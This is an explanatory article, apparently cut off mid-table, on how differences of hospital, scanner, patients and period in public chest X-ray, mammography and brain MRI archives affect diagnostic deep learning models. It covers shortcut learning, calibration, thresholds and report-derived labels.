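# How differences of hospital and period in public medical image archives affect diagnostic deep learning

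## What a diagnostic model learns from an image archive, and what shift means

A diagnostic deep learning model is a neural network that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram, and returns a number for how likely the image is to show a particular disease. Researchers train and test most of these networks on archives, which are public collections of labeled medical images. Each archive comes from particular hospitals, machines, patients and years. A network that scores well on one archive often scores worse on images from another hospital, or from the same hospital some years later. The new images may be harder for the network, or the first score may have been too high because the network had learned to rely on something that appeared alongside the disease in the archive but was not part of the disease.

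### Training and testing

Training starts from images with known labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The network is a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used a fairly ordinary network with 6,963,081 weights. For each image the network returns a score p between 0 and 1, and a loss function turns that score into a penalty. With the usual loss function, binary cross-entropy, the penalty is −log p if the patient has the disease and −log(1 − p) if not. For a diseased image, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. A program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process with the next batch of images.

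No step in this procedure is specific to lungs or tumours, so the model can learn to use any pattern of pixels that lowers the penalty, whether or not a radiologist would recognise it as a sign of disease.

Researchers set aside part of the archive to check the trained network on unfamiliar images. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) followed a typical protocol for detecting glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina. They split an archive into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets. They used the training images to set the network's weights, measured the network on the validation images after each pass through the training set, and kept the version that did best. They used the test images only at the end. When patients have several images each, all of one patient's images have to go into the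 same set, because a network could otherwise score higher on the test by matching a patient's anatomy to a training image. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) archive that Zech and colleagues used, for example, held 112,120 radiographs of 30,805 people.

A test of this kind is an internal test, because the held-out images come from the same source as the training images. It estimates how the network will do on future patients only if future images resemble past ones. Random splitting guarantees this resemblance only within the archive. Cross-validation, in which researchers rotate the held-out part and average the results, does not help. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) points out that any quirk in how a hospital collected its data spreads evenly over all the parts. The obvious check is an external test, which uses images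 from a source that supplied no training images.

### From scores to decisions

A model's output counts as positive when its score is above a chosen operating threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. The right threshold depends on how the model will be used. A tool that sorts urgent cases, for example, needs very high sensitivity and can tolerate false alarms. One common rule is to choose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

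The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three patients with the disease score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three without it score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the diseased patient scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the same scores give a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 67%.

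A doctor who receives a positive result needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive calls that are right. This value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of images that show the disease. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and is used on 10,000 patients.

| | Prevalence 34% | Prevalence 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 3,400 | 120 |
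| Correct positive calls | 3,060 | 108 |
| Healthy patients | 6,600 | 9,880 |
| False positive calls | 660 | 988 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 10% |

The model is equally good in both columns. The two prevalences are roughly the pneumonia rates in the Mount Sinai and NIH collections that Zech and colleagues compared, so the contrast is plausible.

Calibration means agreement between scores and actual disease rates. Among all images with a score of 0.3, a calibrated model should find disease in 30%. It follows that the average score has to equal the prevalence, and so a model calibrated at one prevalence is miscalibrated at another. If nothing but the prevalence has changed, from π to π\*, a formula in Kina and Petersen (2026), *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, converts an old score r into a new one:

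new score = (π\*/π)·r ÷ [(π\*/π)·r + ((1 − π\*)/(1 − π))·(1 − r)]

A score of 0.5 from a model calibrated at 34% prevalence corresponds to a probability of 0.023 at 1.2% prevalence. The best threshold also changes, and validation-set measurements can mislead about performance at the new site, as the experiments in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) showed. Recalibrating, which means refitting the scores or the threshold to new data, takes little work when someone knows the new prevalence, but it also requires that nothing else has changed, which is a harder condition to meet.

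### Four kinds of shift

A site shift is any difference in images, patients or labels between data from different hospitals, and a time-period shift is the same kind of difference between data from earlier and later years. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort these differences by the causal relationships between variables. They write X for the image, Y for the label and Z for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. D marks which data set a case belongs to.

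The direction of the arrows depends on where the label came from. If a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, the image causes the label, and the chain runs Z → X → Y. Castro and colleagues call prediction here causal. If the label is a biopsy result, the disease shapes the anatomy and the anatomy shapes the image, so the chain runs Y → Z → X. The network then predicts a cause from its effect, and the task is anticausal. One can distinguish the two cases by imagining an edit to the image, which could change the radiologist's outline but not the biopsy result.

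The causal chain splits the joint distribution into P(Z), P(X | Z) and P(Y | X), while the anticausal chain splits it into P(Y), P(Z | Y) and P(X | Z). A shift is an arrow from D into one of the variables, which makes that variable's factor differ between the data sets.

| Shift | Direction of task | What differs | Typical sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Causal | Anatomy, P(Z) | Age, sex, ethnicity, habits |
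| Annotation | Causal | Label given the image | Labelling policy, annotators' experience |
| Prevalence | Anticausal | Disease rate, P(Y) | Selection of patients, local disease rates |
| Acquisition | Either | Image given the anatomy | Scanner, resolution, protocol |

(Castro and colleagues add a fifth, manifestation shift, in which the same disease takes a different physical form in different places.)

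The shifts call for different responses. Population shift is in principle the mildest. For example, a research group might train a tumour-outlining network mostly on older patients, and a clinic might then use it on younger ones, whose brains differ in size and appearance. The relation between image and label is the same for both groups, so the network should still work if the training set included enough younger brains. It is not guaranteed to work on images outside the range of the training set.

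Under prevalence shift, diseased images look the same at both sites, as do healthy ones, but their proportions differ, as with the two pneumonia rates above. The conversion formula corrects for this. Annotation shift is much harder to correct. If senior radiologists grade the scans at one hospital and trainees at another, the same image may get two different labels, and adjusting the network cannot settle which is right. Castro and colleagues see little remedy except reconciling the labels or redoing some of them.

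Breast screening provides a clear recent example of acquisition shift. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial model on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three makes of machine. The model scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the median score was 10 for Siemens images, 8 for GE and 3 for Philips. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women, Philips images still scored about ten points lower than the rest. According to the model's manufacturer, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

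In practice, several kinds of shift usually occur together. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) classifies the move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, two large American chest X-ray archives, as a change in scanner, prevalence and population. Zech and colleagues attribute even the gap between 34% and 1.2% pneumonia prevalence partly to sicker patients and partly to a more liberal labelling rule at Mount Sinai.

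The mixture matters because different shifts can have the same effect on a model's outputs. If a model suddenly flags more patients, the disease may have become more common or the scanner may have changed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) that correcting for prevalence can badly damage calibration if the real cause is a change in the images. A change can also be hard to detect from a model's outputs. In their experiments on 250 mammography exams, a statistical test on the outputs detected only 25% of scanner shifts, while tests on features that trained encoders extracted from the images detected at least 80%.

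Labels in the big chest X-ray archives do not fit the scheme neatly. Many come from radiologists' reports, which may draw on blood tests as well as the film, so causation between image and label runs in both directions. If an archive's curators chose cases by both image and diagnosis, their selection can also create a link between an image feature and the disease that does not exist among patients at large.

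### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the disease. The standard example is the chest drain, which doctors insert to treat pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). A drain is easier to see on an X-ray than a small pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen trained a network on CheXpert images in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 25% of the other images. The network's AUC was 0.995 on test images where drain and disease appeared together. It fell to 0.23, far below chance, when the pairing was reversed, because the network usually ranked images with a drain but no pneumothorax above images with pneumothorax but no drain.

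This failure differs from the one on the Philips mammograms. A network that loses accuracy because a new scanner makes images look different may have had an accurate internal score, since it could find the disease at the first hospital. A shortcut inflates the internal score because the test images contain the same coincidence as the training images. The score is then too high even for the first hospital, at least for the patients who matter most, because someone who arrives in the emergency department with an untreated pneumothorax has no drain yet.

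The two scores alone are not enough to tell which failure has occurred, so researchers have to change the images or the labels to find out. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the manner of early COVID-19 studies, with positive films from one source and negative films from another. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. A change in what the label meant could have explained this, because "positive" in the outside archive was based on laboratory tests, regardless of what the film showed. But the gap remained when they counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They then swapped the left and right markers between positive and negative films. The networks' outputs moved with the markers, and changed more than when random patches of the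 same size were swapped.

In the same study, networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets, so a shortcut based on either could still work at a new hospital. A fall in accuracy on outside images is therefore good evidence of a problem, but stable accuracy is weaker evidence that the model has none.

The size of the inflation varies widely. Across 13 data sets that included recordings and clinical notes as well as images, Ong Ly and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.87 on internal tests and 0.68 on external ones. Both shortcuts and genuine shifts contribute to that difference. To isolate part of the effect of shortcuts, they shuffled the contents of every sample, which in an X-ray destroys the anatomy and keeps only the overall distribution of brightness. Networks trained on the shuffled data still had an average AUC of 0.73, compared with the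 0.5 expected if the data contained no such cues.

A network that uses a shortcut may still have learned other things. Kina and Petersen recalibrated their pneumothorax network separately for images with and without drains, and the AUC was 0.73 on both kinds of test image. That is a more believable measure of how well the network detects pneumothorax than 0.995, although the test sets were small and the correction requires knowing which patients have drains.

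### Why the AUC can hold while the threshold fails

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores in the earlier example doesn't change their order, so the AUC is still 0.89. But the highest score is now 0.45, so at the old threshold of 0.5 the model flags nobody, and sensitivity falls from 100% to zero.

A change of scanner can shift a model's scores and make its decision threshold unsuitable. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a threshold for a breast cancer model on one make of scanner and applied it to another make in Hungary. The AUC carried over well, but the Youden index was only 0.295. When they stretched the new scores to match the old distribution, without changing their order, the index rose to 0.651. The method needs no labels but assumes a similar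 prevalence at both sites.

Google's mammography system had the same problem in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts in scans from around 2016 and again in a trial that began in late 2023. But with a threshold set on the older data, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. A new threshold lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The researchers suspect the causes were newer machines, a different mix of cases and a change in the human readers' habits.

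On the Swiss mammograms, a single threshold of 23 flagged 23.5% of Siemens images and 5.0% of Philips images. It caught 90.5% of the cancers on the Siemens machine and 65.7% on the Philips. The best thresholds were 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. Using a threshold of 16 raised the share of cancers caught on the Philips machine to 77.1%. This figure rests on only 35 cancers, but Blum and colleagues still judged performance on that machine to be poor.

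A reported AUC thus leaves out much of what a clinic needs to know. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, add that it treats false negatives and false positives alike, although a missed pneumonia may delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

Resetting the threshold works only if the model still ranks diseased images above healthy ones as well as it did before. In the glaucoma study, this ranking got worse, with average AUC falling from 0.913 on internal tests to 0.702 on external ones. When Rahman and colleagues chose new thresholds using labels for 10% of the new images, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose only from 0.616 to 0.639.

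## How the public archives differ in machines, patients and years

The result of an external test depends a good deal on which two archives a researcher compares. Four archives dominate research on chest X-rays, and each comes from a single hospital. They differ in their patients, machines and years, and in how their curators converted the images into ordinary picture files. Papers that reuse the archives often get these facts wrong, and some of the errors would change how to interpret a test result.

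### Four chest X-ray archives from four hospitals

ChestX-ray14 has the oldest images. For *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) searched the files of the NIH Clinical Center, a research hospital in Maryland, for X-ray reports that mentioned any of eight conditions, such as pneumonia or pneumothorax. They kept 108,948 frontal images from 1992 to 2015, and later expanded the set to 112,120 images and 14 conditions. Such a search would also return reports that mention pneumonia only to rule it out, and 54% of the images have no finding. The disease rates still partly reflect the search terms, and the Clinical Center mostly treats people enrolled in its studies.

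*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains X-rays of inpatients and outpatients taken at Stanford Hospital in California from October 2002 to July 2017. Many of these patients were seriously ill. About 40% of the studies (single examinations with one or more images) show a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, and 56% show a support device such as a tube or a pacemaker. Only 9% have no finding.

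PadChest comes from San Juan Hospital in Alicante, Spain. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019, *PadChest*) started with all the chest X-rays that the hospital's 18 radiologists had reported on between 2009 and 2017, then excluded some. One rule removed images in a format that stores the greys in reverse. Only some manufacturers use this format, so the rule may have removed every image from some machines. The paper gives two totals for the images, 160,868 and 168,861.

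The fourth archive, MIMIC-CXR, comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To build it, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019, *MIMIC-CXR*) listed everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all the chest X-rays the hospital held for those people from the same years. About 66% of the images come from the standard examination, in which the patient stands for one view from behind and one from the side. Another 33% come from portable machines. The split by examination is closer to half and half, because a standard examination usually yields two images and a portable one often yields only one. The archive includes some intensive care patients, and a few images have the name of the unit stamped on them, but Rafferty and Rajan are wrong to describe it as "specifically ICU data". The mistake probably comes from the name, since MIMIC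 stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care.

| Archive | Source and years | Size | Views and equipment | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland, 1992–2015 | 112,120 images, 30,805 patients | Frontal only, about 60% from behind; no machine data | Mean age 47; 5% of images show minors |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, 2002–2017 | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | Frontal and side views, about 13% from behind; manufacturer added in 2024 | Inpatients and outpatients, mean age 60 |
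| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, 2009–2017 | Over 160,000 images, 67,000 patients | Mostly standing views; fixed and mobile machines | All ages, including infants |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 images, 65,379 patients | Two-thirds from standard examinations, one-third portable | Emergency department patients, mean age 60 |
| Indiana | Two Indiana hospital systems, years not given | 7,470 images, 3,955 reports | Frontal and side views | Mean age 50 |

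The mean ages for the three large American archives come from *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*. Rafferty and Rajan state that ChestX-ray14 contains only adults, but *Sex-, Age-, and Projection-Related Variability in Pneumothorax and Pulmonary Mass Detection Frequencies* had to exclude 5,241 images of people under 18 to limit its study to adults.

The Indiana set is small, and Zech's group used it only as an external test for pneumonia. Papers report different sizes for it because the curators gathered 8,121 images and ended up with 7,470, as *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)* explains. Zech's group found that the set had no patient identifiers and gave the patient's sex for only 1,122 of the 3,807 images they used.

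Newer archives draw on many hospitals. ReXGradient-160K, from 2025, has 160,000 studies of 109,487 patients from 79 sites in three American health systems. It is far more varied than a single-hospital archive, but a random split of it is still not an external test, because images from most sites would appear in both the training and test sets. Researchers would have to hold out whole sites to avoid this.

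### Portable machines and the direction of the beam

A patient who can stand usually faces the detector while the beam enters from behind, which gives a PA (posterior-anterior) view. If the patient is too ill to stand, staff wheel a portable machine to the bed, put the detector behind the patient's back and take an AP (anterior-posterior) view from the front.

The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in an AP view it is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. The magnification is the distance from the X-ray source to the detector, divided by the distance from the source to the heart. If a fixed machine's source is 180 cm from the detector and the heart is 8 cm from the detector, the magnification is 180/172, or 1.05. With a portable machine at 100 cm and the heart 15 cm from the detector, it is 100/85, or 1.18, so the same heart looks about 12% wider. Bustos and colleagues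 warn that a network trained on few AP images may mistake this for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Posture also changes how fluid around the lung appears. In a standing patient, the fluid settles at the bottom and forms a curved upper edge, while in someone lying down it spreads out and makes the whole side of the chest look hazier.

The archives differ widely in their proportions of PA and AP images. *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* reports about three PA images for every two AP images in ChestX-ray14. *RoentMod* uses only the PA images of adults in CheXpert, which leaves 29,453 images, about 13% of the archive. Some studies, such as Rafferty and Rajan's, use only PA images so that the view cannot affect the comparison. This removes the difference in geometry but also most of the sickest patients, and it cuts CheXpert far more than ChestX-ray14.

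The recorded view is not always reliable either. In PadChest, 20,367 images had no view information, so Bustos and colleagues used a neural network to fill it in.

### What the curators did to the images

Hospitals store X-rays as DICOM files, which hold the pixel values together with details of the machine and its settings. Most networks train on smaller, simpler files converted from DICOM, and each team did the conversion in its own way.

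Wang and colleagues used the display settings in the DICOM file to choose the range of greys, and shrank each image to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. A chest X-ray often measures about 2,000 × 3,000 pixels, so this shrinks one side by a factor of two and the other by three, which distorts the shape of the chest. They released no DICOM files, so outside researchers cannot redo the conversion. Bustos and colleagues also used the display settings but kept the images at full size, and their archive, PadChest, takes up a terabyte.

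CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR went through a harsher step, histogram equalisation. The software replaces each grey value v with 255 × F(v), where F(v) is the share of pixels in that image that are no brighter than v. If 40% of the pixels have a value of 60 or less, 60 becomes 102. This makes all grey values roughly equally common. The code for CheXpert in *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) does this, as does the conversion described in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). Equalisation reduces differences in overall brightness between machines. It also makes each pixel's new value depend on the whole image, so a large white effusion on one side changes the greys of the healthy lung on the other.

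As a result, only two of the four archives have flattened greys, and this difference has nothing to do with their patients or machines. A network could probably tell many of the images apart by this difference alone. Researchers can avoid the problem in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert by starting from the DICOM files, which Chambon and colleagues released for CheXpert in 2024. The new CheXpert files also have fields for the manufacturer and the exposure settings.

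Downsampling makes the archives more alike, but it may erase small nodules. *SHAMSUL* (2023) notes that the images in CheXpert's small version are roughly 390 × 320 pixels. Zech and colleagues shrank every image to 224 × 224, which leaves less than 1% of the pixels in a typical original.

### How much age and sex explain

Pleural effusion appears in 40% of CheXpert images and 12% of ChestX-ray14 images. In *Apples-to-Apples*, Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much of such gaps comes from age and sex alone. People aged 80 or over account for 16% of CheXpert images and 1% of ChestX-ray14 images, while people under 40 account for 14% and 32%.

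The researchers used direct standardisation, an old method from epidemiology. They divided the images into ten groups by age and sex and calculated the disease rate p in each CheXpert group. They then averaged these rates, giving each group a weight w equal to its share of ChestX-ray14:

standardised prevalence = Σ w·p

This is the rate CheXpert would have if its patients had the same mix of ages and sexes as those in ChestX-ray14.

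| Finding | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | CheXpert, standardised | Share of gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus) | 4.2% | 6.1% | 5.7% | about 25% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 10.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 40% |
| Pleural effusion | 11.9% | 40.0% | 31.1% | 32% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung) | 2.1% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 32% |
| Cardiomegaly | 2.5% | 11.9% | 9.1% | 31% |

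On these figures, age and sex explain roughly 25 to 40% of the differences. But a second table in the same paper contradicts them. The second table's standardised rates are 39.2% for effusion and 23.1% for oedema, which would mean that age and sex explain only about 3% of either gap. Its rate for atelectasis is 15.5%, which is higher than the rate before standardisation. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Every standardised rate in the first table may also be slightly too low. CheXpert has only three images of anyone under 18, all of girls, while boys under 18 make up 2.7% of ChestX-ray14, and the researchers' spreadsheet may have counted the missing boys' disease rate as zero.

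Even on the higher estimates, most of the gap remains. Some of it must reflect how ill the patients were, and some reflects the labels. Badawy and colleagues counted a finding as absent whenever CheXpert's label was "uncertain". Irvin and colleagues report that consolidation is positive in 6.8% of studies and uncertain in another 12.8%. Counting the uncertain studies as positive would widen the gap with ChestX-ray14 from about 2 percentage points to about 15, whereas age and sex account for half a point.

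### Mammograms on film and on digital detectors

Older mammography archives contain scans of film. The film's grain shows up as fine speckle and the scanner adds noise, which makes it harder to see the tiny specks of calcium that can be the first sign of cancer. Digital machines record the image directly, and Petrini and Kim (2026) judge the quality substantially better in *A Comprehensive Study of Transfer Learning, Resolution Reduction, and Multi-View Classification*. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) list twelve mammography archives, eight of them public, in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*.

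| Archive | Released | Image type | Size | Case mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIAS | 1994 | Scanned film | 322 images, 161 women | Normal, benign and malignant |
| DDSM | 1996 | Scanned film | 2,620 cases | Normal, benign and malignant |
| CBIS-DDSM | 2017 | Scanned film | 1,644 cases, 3,103 images | Benign and malignant lesions only |
| INbreast | 2011 | Digital | 115 cases, 410 images | Normal and suspicious |
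| CMMD | 2022 | Digital | 1,775 patients, 3,712 images | Benign and malignant lesions only |
| RSNA | 2022 | Digital | About 54,700 images | About 2% positive |
| VinDr-Mammo | 2023 | Digital | 5,000 exams, 20,000 images | 5% suspicious |
| Newfoundland | 2024–2025 | Digital | 5,997 exams | 2.5% suspicious |

The largest collections are harder to get. OPTIMAM, from Britain, has 172,282 cases and a commercial licence. CSAW (Cohort of Screen-Aged Women), from Stockholm, covers about 500,000 women, but its public offshoot, CSAW-M, offers 10,020 images at only 632 × 512 pixels. EMBED, from Emory University in Atlanta, has 3.65 million images, and anyone can apply to download part of it. OPTIMAM and CSAW both come from screening programmes, although Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues list them as not doing so.

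Counts are unreliable here as well. In *LUMINA*, Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026) give 2,620 patients and 10,239 images for CBIS-DDSM. The patient count is the figure for the original DDSM, and the image count probably includes the lesion outlines and close-ups that come with each mammogram. *LUMINA* gives 1,970 patients for the RSNA set, while Petrini and Kim give almost 8,000.

Each manufacturer's software adjusts the contrast of digital images in its own way before a radiologist sees them. Pan and colleagues collected mammograms from six makes of machine at one hospital in Istanbul. Some machines used lower-energy X-rays, which bring out soft tissue, and others used higher-energy ones, which emphasise dense structures such as calcium deposits. Fujifilm machines stored the greys in reverse. The Istanbul images had 12 to 14 bits per pixel, or 4,096 to 16,384 possible greys, while CMMD's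 have 8 bits, or 256 greys. The make of machine can matter a great deal, as in the Swiss programme, where one model scored Siemens and Philips images very differently.

Image quality may affect which training methods work. Petrini and Kim found that training a network first on small patches around lesions helped on VinDr-Mammo but not on the scanned films of CBIS-DDSM. The two archives also define a positive case differently, so the use of film may not fully explain the different results.

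The case mix differs even more than the images do. In a screening programme, fewer than 2% of women have cancer. Curators often enrich an archive with cancers because a network needs many examples, and CBIS-DDSM and CMMD contain no normal examinations. Most of their cancers are also fairly obvious, according to Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues. Success at separating malignant from benign lesions in these archives is therefore not evidence that a network can find a faint cancer among thousands of normal breasts. To measure its false alarm rate on healthy women, researchers must take normal images from elsewhere, and then the source of an image predicts its label, as in the early COVID-19 studies.

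The Newfoundland set is the only public one that Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues regard as a true screening population. Radiologists marked 149 of its 5,997 examinations as suspicious, which is 2.5%, although the paper gives 1.29%.

### Brain scans from research volunteers

The chest X-ray archives contain images that hospitals took while caring for patients, whereas most public brain MRI scans come from research studies, which choose their volunteers and often their scanners.

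The technical differences that matter most are field strength, sequence and manufacturer. Field strength, measured in tesla (T), is the strength of the scanner's magnet. A 3 T scanner gets roughly twice the signal of a 1.5 T one, but it changes the contrast between tissues and makes the brightness less even across the head. The sequence is the programme of radio pulses and magnetic field changes that the scanner runs, and it determines which tissues look bright. Manufacturers implement similar sequences differently, and their scanners distort the image in slightly different ways. Even small distortions can matter in Alzheimer's disease, because a network may have to detect modest shrinkage in the hippocampus, a small brain structure involved in memory.

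| Archive | Where and when | Size | Scanners | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | Over 50 sites in the US and Canada, since 2005 | About 800 in the first phase, more since | 1.5 T at first, later 3 T; GE, Philips and Siemens | Aged 55–90; healthy, mildly impaired or with Alzheimer's |
| OASIS-1 and OASIS-3 | Washington University, St. Louis | 416 and 1,378 | Siemens, 1.5 T and 3 T | Aged 18–96 and 42–95; healthy or with dementia |
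| AIBL | Perth and Melbourne, since 2006 | 1,112 at the start, about a quarter with scans | 1.5 T and 3 T | Aged 60 and over |
| ABIDE I and II | 17 and 19 sites | 1,112 and 1,114 | 3 T, several makes | Autistic people and controls, many of them children |
| UK Biobank | Dedicated centres in England, since 2014 | 100,000 by 2025 | Identical Siemens 3 T | Aged 40–69 when they joined |
| Cam-CAN | Cambridge, England | About 650 with scans | One Siemens 3 T | Aged 18–88, from the general population |

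ADNI, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, is the standard source for dementia research. Its first phase scanned everyone at 1.5 T and a minority at 3 T as well. The next phases, ADNI-GO and ADNI-2, moved to 3 T and changed the main sequence on GE scanners. ADNI-3 introduced faster sequences, and ADNI-4 has prioritized recruiting groups that earlier phases largely missed. Early and late ADNI scans therefore differ in scanners and volunteers as well as in date.

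Recruitment enriches some of these archives with disease cases, much as curators enrich mammography sets. ADNI's first phase aimed for 200 people with Alzheimer's, 400 with mild cognitive impairment and 200 healthy controls, and it excluded people with many of the other conditions common among older memory-clinic patients. AIBL followed ADNI's scanning protocol, so it is an easier test for a model trained on ADNI than ordinary hospital scans would be. The ABIDE sites, by contrast, scanned their volunteers under their own protocols before pooling the data. UK Biobank and Cam-CAN have very consistent images but few people with dementia, and UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the British population.

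### Which dates survive

Comparing images from different years requires knowing when they were taken, but privacy rules give curators a reason to remove the dates. American rules allow curators to release the year of an examination but not the day. Several archives leave out the year too.

| Archive | Date information |
|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | Follow-up number and patient's age, no dates |
| CheXpert | Order of each patient's studies |
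| PadChest | Study date |
| MIMIC-CXR | Shifted dates, between 2100 and 2200 |
| Indiana | None |
| DDSM | Dates of the film and of the scan |
| EMBED | Shifted dates |
| ADNI, AIBL, UK Biobank | Scan date |
| OASIS-3 | Days since the person joined |
| ABIDE | None |

In MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a different amount, so two people X-rayed on the same day in 2012 might appear under 2131 and 2178. The time of day and the intervals between one patient's X-rays are still correct, but the season and the day of the week are lost. Researchers can recover a rough date from MIMIC-IV, a linked set of hospital records that gives a three-year window for each patient, such as 2011–2013.

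Chambon and colleagues ranked each patient's CheXpert reports chronologically. Software replaced the real dates in the reports with invented ones, so sorting the archive by those dates would produce a meaningless order.

PadChest looks like the best of the four large chest archives for comparing years. *PadChest-GR* (2024) used PadChest's date field to find each patient's previous X-ray. But physicians hand-labelled only reports from 2014 to 2017, and a neural network labelled the rest. A difference between PadChest's early and late years could therefore come from the labels, the patients or the machines.

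## How the archives were labelled, and how far the labels can be trusted

Most labels in the four large chest X-ray archives come from programs that searched radiologists' reports, not the images, for the names of diseases. Radiologists wrote these reports after looking at the X-rays during the patients' care. A label can be wrong because the program misread the report. Even a label that accurately reflects the report may not match what another radiologist sees on the image.

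### From report to label

The labelling program that Irvin and colleagues wrote for CheXpert, which Johnson and colleagues also ran on MIMIC-CXR, works in three stages. It first searches the impression, the radiologist's closing summary, for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then uses grammatical rules to identify negative and uncertain mentions, and treats the rest as positive. Finally, it combines the mentions into one label for each of 14 categories. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, negative if all are negative, and blank if there are no mentions.

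Irvin and colleagues print this example from Stanford:

| Wording in the report | Resulting label |
|---|---|
| "unremarkable cardiomediastinal silhouette" | Enlarged heart and central chest: negative |
| "diffuse reticular pattern" (a fine network of lines) | Lung opacity: positive |
| "can be seen with an atypical infection" | Pneumonia: uncertain |
| "no focal consolidation" | Consolidation: negative |
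| "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" | Both negative |
| "old right rib fractures" | Fracture: positive |

Every label here is correct under the program's rules, but the fractures are old and the labelling scheme has no category for past findings. A network trained on these labels therefore learns to put healed and fresh fractures in the same class.

The program can misread negation. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" contains a word that usually signals a denial, so the program has to check for "cannot exclude" before it applies its negation rules. It still mislabels some other phrases. Rafferty and Rajan show a MIMIC-CXR report that concludes "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which the program labelled as pneumonia, probably because "no" belongs grammatically to "consolidation". No rule then applied to "pneumonia", and the program counted the mention as positive by default.

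Irvin and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, where 1 is perfect) was 0.95 for detecting negation and 0.85 for detecting uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues then tested it on 687 Boston reports labelled by a radiologist. For the common findings, its negation scores stayed fairly high, but its uncertainty scores dropped.

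| Uncertain mentions of | F1 at Stanford | F1 in Boston | Uncertain cases in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.94 | 0.40 | 17 |
| Consolidation | 0.92 | 0.21 | 17 |
| Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.47 | 62 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.76 | 0.17 | 8 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.71 | 0.51 | 18 |

Some of these counts are very small, but the scores fell for every finding in the table. A change of hospital also affects the labelling program, which was developed on Stanford reports. At Stanford it clearly outperformed the older method behind the NIH labels, but in Boston a version of that older method, using CheXpert's list of phrases, was better at identifying uncertainty for most findings.

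### One sentence under four sets of rules

Stanford radiologists very often write that "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation". The label that results depends on the archive.

| Who or what assigns the label | Atelectasis | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 program | Negative | Negative |
| CheXpert program (CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR) | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| PadChest rules | Positive | Positive |
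| Radiologists reading the CheXpert images | Often positive | Often negative |

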